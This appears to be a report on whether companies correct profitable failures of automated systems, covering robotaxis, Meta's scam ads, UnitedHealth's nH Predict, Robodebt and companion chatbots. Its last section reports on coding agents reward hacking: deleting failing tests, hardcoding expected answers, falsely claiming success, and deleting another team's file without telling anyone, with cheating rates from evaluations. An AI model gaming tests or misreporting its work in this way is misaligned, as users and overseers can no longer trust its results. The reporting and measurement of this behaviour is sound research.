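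On 11 November the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem. The agency called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). In response, Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, although it noted that nobody had been hurt (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). Within days it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026)).

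Waymo has done less about parking violations, which cost it little. San Francisco gave the company 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008 (Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The city issued 4,178 in 2025 and almost as many in the first six and a half months of 2026. Waymo's fleet was growing, so each car may not have parked any worse, but there is no sign that the company corrected the problem. In Austin, Waymo cars have parked in tow-away zones 64 times (Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*).

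In the repair condition, q is close to one for parking violations, since a ticket identifies the car and the company pays it. But D is tiny. The San Francisco fines average about $115 each and total roughly $1,700 a day, for a company with thousands of cars, and stopping illegally presumably lets a car pick up passengers where they are standing. Better detection would not change Waymo's behaviour here, but a higher fine or a threat to its permits might.

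### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Some drivers stop watching. In December 2023, after a federal investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more warnings for inattentive drivers.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a recall query into whether the new software worked. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes to which drivers' misuse of Autopilot had apparently contributed. Cars with the new software had also crashed. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

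Waymo gains almost nothing when its cars pass a stopped school bus, but Tesla has a reason to prefer mild warnings over a stronger fix. Its customers pay partly for the chance to relax, and frequent warnings make the product less pleasant to use. This incentive does not prove that Tesla chose mild warnings for that reason. Tesla can also blame the driver, who has agreed to pay attention.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami partly rejected that defence. It found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The crash happened more than four years before the recall, so the verdict is not evidence of whether the recall worked, though it does raise the financial risk of future lawsuits.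 In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. The marketing matters because a driver who thinks the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road.

### Whether one company's crash teaches another

Bauranov argues that robotaxi companies keep repeating each other's failures. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier hooked onto the car. The car tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles before it stopped. Like Cruise's car, it kept moving after a collision when it should have stayed still. According to Bauranov, robotaxis also kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years after the Cruise crash.

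Bauranov blames the lack of any rule requiring companies to apply lessons from each other's failures. NHTSA can make a company recall vehicles that share a faulty design, but Cruise's recall did not oblige Waymo to check its own cars for the same behaviour. Competitors may not even learn enough to check voluntarily, since companies publish little about their accidents and NHTSA's database shows only redacted versions of Tesla's incident summaries.

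Aviation has a stronger tool, the airworthiness directive. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directive specifies the condition, what operators must do and the deadline, and an airline may not legally fly an affected plane that does not comply. Bauranov cites Air France Flight 447 as an example of how widely the lessons of a crash can spread. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the pilots held it in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 planes, and airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude.

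Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA a similar power over robotaxis. When one company's car failed dangerously, NHTSA would describe the behaviour, and every other company would have to test for it, fix it and prove that it had done so by a deadline. NHTSA would not tell them how to write the software. It would also collect reports of near misses, and independent analysts would publish accounts of the most serious incidents.

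Bauranov's proposal would go further than aviation's rule. An airworthiness directive normally applies to one aircraft design, and it helps airlines learn from each other's problems because many of them fly the same plane. Robotaxi companies mostly write their own software, so the proposal would be like ordering Airbus to look for a fault found in a Boeing. It may still be a good idea, since cars with quite different software can drag someone in the same way.

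Such a directive would have done little about most of the failures described here, however. By Bauranov's own figures, Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. Its cars passed school buses and entered construction zones after the company had studied those failures and tried to fix them, so it already knew about the problems. A directive would help more with a failure that another company had already solved, and it will become more useful as Waymo's competitors grow.

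Aviation's record also includes a serious lapse. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In an emergency directive nine days later, the FAA told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond, but it did not require any change to MCAS. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

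On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The model did not return to service in the United States for about 20 months.

The November 2018 directive reached every airline with the plane within days, as Bauranov would want. But it left the faulty system in place and relied on pilots to cope with it. This was partly because Boeing employees had misled the FAA about MCAS before the plane entered service, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors. A rule for sharing lessons can spread only what the regulator has understood, and a company that hides information can delay that understanding for years. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would also have cost Boeing and its customers a great deal of money, when the evidence was still incomplete.

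### A good record with recurring failures

Waymo's cars nonetheless crash much less often than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities up to January 2025. The peer-reviewed study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with suspected serious or fatal injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying its cars have twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, which is equivalent to the 92% reduction.

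Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and they had to estimate how many human crashes never reach police records. But an error in that estimate would have to be enormous to explain a difference this large. A more important limitation is that their data end before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus failure, and before Waymo opened freeway rides to the general public.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Bauranov reports two deaths in 200 million miles up to February 2026, or 1.0 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for American traffic as a whole. With only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth of the national rate to three times it. The count also doesn't show who caused the crashes, and the national rate includes fast rural roads where robotaxis rarely drive.

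A company's crash rate can fall while its cars keep repeating the same failure, because a failure doesn't always cause a crash. Waymo said in January 2026 that none of its school-bus incidents had involved a collision (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)), and it reported no collisions in the freeway incidents that led to the California ban. A comparison of crash rates would therefore count all of these incidents as safe driving. Waymo's chief safety officer also said the company was confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That may be true, given that five people drove past the same bus in Austin. Testing it would require counting how often Waymo cars and human drivers meet a stopped school bus and how often each fails to wait.

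## Leaks, lawsuits and inquiries: failures that paid

Some deployers make or save money from the way their systems fail, unlike Waymo, which earned almost nothing when its cars drove past stopped school buses. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these deployers know they benefit, but internal records can show it. Such records usually become public because an employee leaks them, a court orders the firm to hand them over, or a government inquiry demands them.

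Evidence from leaks, lawsuits and inquiries varies in strength. A document is something staff wrote at the time. An allegation is one side's account in a lawsuit. A finding is an official body's conclusion after looking at evidence, and a verdict is a jury's decision, which a higher court may overturn.

The available internal records come from a skewed selection of firms. Somebody has to leak or sue, and people who do so choose the documents that help their case. If a firm quietly corrects a profitable failure, nobody has much reason to leak the memo, and a firm that never studied its failures has no memo to leak. Internal records can therefore show that some deployers knowingly left profitable failures uncorrected, but not how common this is. A damning memo may also record only one team's opinion, which executives rejected for reasons they wrote down elsewhere or not at all.

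### Facebook's feed

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed its ranking algorithm to favour posts likely to start conversations, because it wanted more of what it called "meaningful social interactions". A like added one point to a post's score, while a long comment could add 30. People also write long comments when they are angry, and staff warned that the change was rewarding outrage, according to leaked documents. Some European political parties told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. Facebook replied that political division existed long before the change.

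Staff also proposed fixes. One was to remove the extra weight that the algorithm gave to posts it predicted people would reshare repeatedly. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. An undated internal plan would have extended the change to all posts in countries that Facebook considered at risk, because its software often failed to recognise political posts there. The staff who wrote the plan expected the change to reduce misinformation, and intended to measure its effect on the company's growth figures.

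*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) gives the clearest record of such a trade-off. It describes experiments that Facebook staff called "P(Bad for the World)". Staff had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. They trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed. This made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced "sessions", the company's measure of how often people opened Facebook.

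The team then tried a weaker version, which covered more posts but moved each one down less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. According to the team's internal summary, they tried something else because the first results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

In terms of the repair condition, Facebook corrected the failure up to the point where correction began to reduce visits. That partial correction may still have been useful. Roose and colleagues do not report how far sessions fell or how many objectionable posts each version removed, so we cannot compare the harm Facebook accepted with the visits it kept. A Facebook spokesman said that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true of the decision as a whole, but it does not contradict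 the team's account of why it dropped the stronger version.

The trade-off was probably not limited to one algorithm. When researchers working with Meta removed reshared posts from some users' feeds in 2020, those users saw less content from untrustworthy sources but clicked and reacted less, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

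Besides losing visits, Facebook may have feared a political backlash. It had a tool that told people when they had shared false news about Covid-19, and staff wanted to use it for other subjects. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed this because most of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible, disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped. If the two people were right, the risk of a backlash belongs in C, the cost of the fix, and would have mattered even if the tool had not reduced visits.

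After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the change permanent. Facebook therefore had a working fix and used it when the danger seemed greatest.

### Meta's scam advertisements

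Meta's automated systems choose which advertisements each person sees and estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud. The system that chooses advertisements learns from clicks, so people who click on a scam are likely to see more scams, and the fraud detection system lets many fraudsters through. Reuters obtained internal documents about these failures and published a series of articles on them from November 2025. The full articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

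| What Meta's documents contain | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| An estimate that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | The estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads |
| A rule to ban advertisers only when the software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and to charge other suspects more | Higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and scam reports fell in tests |
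| A limit on the revenue that enforcement could cost in the first half of 2025: 0.15%, or about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| A decision by leaders to act only in response to impending regulation | This is not company policy |

Meta later gave a lower figure. The Media Leader quotes a company representative as saying "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That would still be $5 billion to $7 billion.

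The 95% rule says something about how Meta weighed its mistakes. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs H and leaving a fraudster alone costs F. If the software thinks an advertiser is a fraud with probability p, a ban is worthwhile when

pF > (1 − p)H

With a threshold of 0.95, the two sides are equal when H is 19 times F, so the rule makes sense only if losing one honest advertiser is as bad as keeping 19 fraudsters. That could be true for Meta, since honest advertisers may stay for years and fraudsters also pay for their ads, but it is very unlikely to be true for the people who lose their savings. The higher prices somewhat reduce the harm from this rule because they make fraud less profitable, though Meta also earns more from each scam ad it sells.

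The 0.15% limit was small compared with the problem. Meta staff wrote in a November 2024 document that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Enforcement was allowed to cost $135 million, about 4% of that amount, and this total also had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake.

We can put some of Meta's own numbers into the repair condition. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Even if Meta were certain to pay the full billion every year, avoiding that penalty would mean giving up $7 billion a year in revenue from the riskiest ads. Staff made the same comparison, writing that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Scams also annoy users, which adds something to S, the loss from a bad product. In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, since those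 scams could upset advertisers and public figures, whose anger could cost Meta money.

This arithmetic overstates the loss in one respect. Meta sells its advertising space by auction, so when it blocks a scam ad, another ad usually takes the space. Scammers paid the $7 billion, but Meta would have lost only the difference between that and the next-highest bids.

#### A fix that worked and then stopped

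In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and again let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

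Meta told Reuters that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order it shut down, and that he told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not find out exactly what he had said. Even so, the sequence of events rules out the most innocent explanation, that nobody knew how to reduce the fraud. Ten percentage points of Meta's $18.4 billion in annual Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion. When staff later asked whether Meta would punish large agencies whose accounts ran banned ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

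#### What Taiwan changed

Meta knew that checking the identity of every advertiser would be a broader fix. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is as much as $9.9 billion in the first year. They thought the company could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks, but Meta decided to do so only where the law required it.

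Taiwan's regulators required Meta to verify its advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profits in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry says that ads for investment scams fell by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found an immediate reduction in scam ads of up to 29%. The ministry was counting two kinds of scam over a longer period, and it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads.

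This is unusually good evidence that penalties change behaviour, because Meta's staff wrote down the comparison they were making. But the correction did not extend to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked ads instead and recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff noted in March 2025 that the harm would move there too.

Japan had less success. Its regulators were using Meta's public Ad Library, a searchable database of ads, to judge how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta's staff worked out which words people searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared. Meta says this was not misleading, because the deleted ads disappeared from its platforms too. They did, and removing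 them protected some people, but a regulator who saw the clean results would have been misled about the ads Meta had not searched for. In the repair condition, this lowered q, the chance that somebody notices the harm and traces it.

#### Changes since the leak

Meta says that user reports of scam ads fell by more than half in the 18 months before November 2025. This is encouraging, but some users may have stopped reporting because their reports achieved nothing. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

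Advertiser verification is easier to measure. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and The Record reports that Meta wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. When asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a risk-based approach. In one of Meta's analyses from Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced about twice as many problematic ads as verified ones, so the unverified 10% of revenue will probably include more than its share of scams.

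American courts have not yet made scam ads expensive for platforms. In a class action from September 2026, three users allege that Meta helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency ads (Kitson 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so it matters whether Meta did more than publish the ads. When a Reuters reporter placed test ads promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's AI tool offered to add the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

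In another case, the Consumer Federation of America disputes that Section 230 covers scam ads (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). A California judge called its arguments against a third lawsuit "very compelling" (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Meta's staff thought that new rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Because that is almost as much as worldwide verification would cost, such rules could do far more to change Meta's calculation than the fines it was expecting.

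### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for people over 65. Some patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has a program called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need that care by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones.

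The plaintiffs in a class action filed in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

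The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients do. Many news stories have repeated both figures. The plaintiffs also allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the program's prediction. UnitedHealth denies the central claim, and told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. It said that it follows the government's criteria and the terms of each plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

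The 90% is not the program's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans that people under 65 buy on public marketplaces. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover every type of care and do not separate out denials involving nH Predict.

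To see how an error can pay, suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for care that would have cost $10,000 each.

| | Figures in the complaint | Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who appeal | 2 | 120 |
| Denials reversed | 1.8 | 96 |
| Care the insurer then pays for | $18,000 | $960,000 |
| Savings it keeps | $9,982,000 | $9,040,000 |

With the better figures, there are sixty times as many appeals, but the insurer still keeps 90% of the savings. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 704 patients would have gone without care that the insurer owed them, or paid for it themselves. The true number is probably lower, for the reason just given, but nobody has reviewed the unappealed denials.

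An insurer that loses an appeal generally pays only for the care it already owed. In this example, only 96 of the 1,000 denials are reversed, so each reversal would have to cost the insurer about ten times as much as the care to remove the profit. This is Polinsky and Shavell's rule for punitive damages applied to an insurance claim. Automatic appeals would have a similar effect, because a wrong denial would save money only until somebody reviewed it.

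In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) recounts. This fits the plaintiffs' account but does not establish that the program decided the claims or that the additional denials were wrong, since UnitedHealth could have tightened its rules at the same time.

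The court dismissed several of the lawsuit's claims because federal law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it rewarded the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board concluded. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. If the program only guided staff, as UnitedHealth says, these documents should support that claim.

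The plaintiffs want damages partly for having overpaid for insurance that was worth less than UnitedHealth promised. UnitedHealth has asked to add a defence that would protect prices it has filed with the government, and the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company waited too long. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began and too late to help patients such as Lokken.

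### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated calculation to look for people it had overpaid in welfare, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme involved no machine learning and no company.

The scheme wrongly treated annual income as if people had earned it evenly through the year. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office supplied a figure for the whole year, which the scheme divided by 26. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings in those months. The calculation assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income. To disprove the resulting debt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes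 several years old.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts this way might be unlawful. Officials still let the cabinet believe that no new legislation was needed. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, rejected the commission's findings against him and said officials had advised him the scheme was lawful.

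The government had counted on more than a billion dollars in savings, so ministers and officials had something to lose by stopping. Although the government had no customers or profits to protect, the expected savings played the same role as R does for a company. The people who received the demands could not switch to another provider, and many had little money for a lawyer.

Individual challenges did not stop it either. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against debts calculated this way. The government accepted these rulings rather than appealing, and an appeal could have produced a public judgment that applied to everyone. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court, the government reduced her debt to zero before the judges could rule on whether it was lawful. Each time, the government corrected one debt and kept using the calculation.

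The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government was about to lose another Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato. The government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt was invalid. In a settlement that the court approved in 2021, it agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.8 billion in debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The illegal calculation had lasted more than four years, although the government's own lawyers had questioned it at the start. The state eventually paid far more than it would have cost to ask people for their payslips or check with their employers.

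### Companion chatbots and children

Companion chatbots play a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, and some of their users are children. The companies that make them want people to keep talking, and a character that flirts or claims to be lonely may hold a user's attention better than one that suggests the user get some sleep.

In August 2025, Reuters described a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave examples. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the examples were mistakes and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

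Staff had reviewed and approved the rule, so it was not a malfunction. Former and current employees told Reuters that the rule reflected pressure to increase engagement. Two said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

The quick change also covered only part of what Reuters had found. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults, and the document did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people. In March 2025, a Meta chatbot character called Big sis Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke, that it was real. It invited him to an apartment in New York and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later.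 Meta declined to comment on his death. Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still proposing dates to users.

Character.AI, a start-up with far fewer products than Meta, faced lawsuits earlier. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued it, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company declined to comment on the lawsuit but pointed to safeguards it had introduced for children. That December it announced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents. More families sued during 2025, and a judge allowed the Florida case to proceed. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it did so by late November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases. No court ruled on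 whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

The ban, which came 13 months after the Florida lawsuit, went much further than the first safeguards and gave up some of the company's most devoted users. We cannot tell how much the lawsuits contributed to it, because in the meantime regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and senators had proposed a ban for minors. The company relied on users to state their age honestly or on software to estimate it, so some children will have got through.

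Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a new version with parental controls. The company was days away from a trial in New Mexico over children's safety.

### The verdicts of 2026 and what they cost

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded about $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. The companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site.

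The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. This helped them get around Section 230, because they were blaming the companies for what they had built rather than for what other users had posted. Neither case was mainly about chatbots, but the same argument could apply to them with greater force, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model.

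The sums are small for Meta. It took in about $450 million a day in 2024, so the New Mexico penalty amounts to about 20 hours of revenue and its share of the Los Angeles award to about 13 minutes. If the verdicts influence Meta, it will be because thousands of families, school districts and states have similar claims. If 2,000 of those claims each cost Meta the $4.2 million it owes in Los Angeles, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about 5% of a year's revenue. Most claims will probably settle for less or fail, but a company deciding whether to redesign its feed would have to take the possibility of a total that large seriously.

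It is too early to tell whether the verdicts changed any products, and the major changes to chatbots for children came before them. The threat of liability may have contributed to those changes, since both Character.AI and Meta acted while facing lawsuits. Taiwan's fines worked faster and more visibly than any of these cases. Meta knew the fine for each violation in advance, the authorities could detect violations themselves, and the total would have wiped out the profit from staying in the market. An American plaintiff has to prove, often years later, that a product caused a particular injury, and the company can afford to appeal.

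## Tests and disclosures: which frontier-model failures have been reduced

Scam ads and wrongly denied claims can make or save money for the companies responsible, but a coding agent that cheats is bad for business once customers find out. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. The agent can't find the bug, so it deletes the failing test or adds a line that prints the answer the test expects. The tests now pass, but the program still doesn't work. This is called reward hacking. The programmer can discover it by reading and running the code, and can quickly switch to a competitor's model. Reward hacking should therefore be the frontier-model failure that customers are most likely to get corrected.

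### Cheating in code since 2025

In early 2025 many programmers complained that new models, especially Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed tests by writing code that worked only for those tests. That May, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) said the next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said the new model had deceived users in 2.1% of its reasoning answers, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3.

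Anthropic also gives its models coding problems that are impossible to solve, so the only honest result is to report failure. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rate on these problems as 37.5%, down from 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20.0% of them and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. These rates are high because the models can't succeed without cheating.

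Later releases did not improve on every measure. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model reports that it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But its overall behaviour was slightly worse than Opus 5's, partly because it more readily accepted users' claims that they had permission for something.

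OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what users wanted, but did so more often than GPT-5.5. On a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's work, the flagship version of GPT-5.6 scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them because it wanted a model that could do more on its own. Customers want that too. An agent that asks permission before every step destroys less work but is less useful, so fixing this failure could cost OpenAI some revenue.

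Real use gives a better idea of how often agents mislead people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to grade about 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Agents oversold their success blatantly or with serious consequences in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Transluce's rate could be lower because of newer models, easier work or more careful users. At the 1.8% rate, a company that ran 1,000 sessions a week would get about 18 such cases.

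Users probably miss many reward hacks. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking. Users quickly notice when an agent does something they didn't ask for, but they can mistake a successful cheat for finished work.

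Cheating is also more common on hard tasks. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Total cheating could therefore rise as customers hand over longer tasks, even if each new model cheats less on any given task.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Until recently, most public figures on cheating came from the companies that built the models. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker with its own results for 20 models. It tests each agent in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was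 still using and told no one.

The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
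| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. If every scenario had just one variant, 0.8% would be one instance of cheating in 125 runs, and the order of the leading models could easily change in a second test. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

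OpenAI and Anthropic have both made cheating rare on ordinary tasks, which shows that firms can do it. The fix may still be expensive for a company that has to work out the method itself, because competitors have no duty to share theirs. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company can do much better than its worst result, although it may have learned how only after releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are also Google's cheaper line, and it may have put less work into them.

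The evidence that buyers force firms to fix cheating is weaker. Both companies at the top of the ranking sell popular coding agents, and unhappy programmers probably did push them to improve. But Google and the maker of Grok also sell to programmers, and they released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Akerlof's problem of hidden quality applies here too, because buyers had no independent ranking to consult when these models came out, and a cheating agent can look more successful than an honest one that reports failure.

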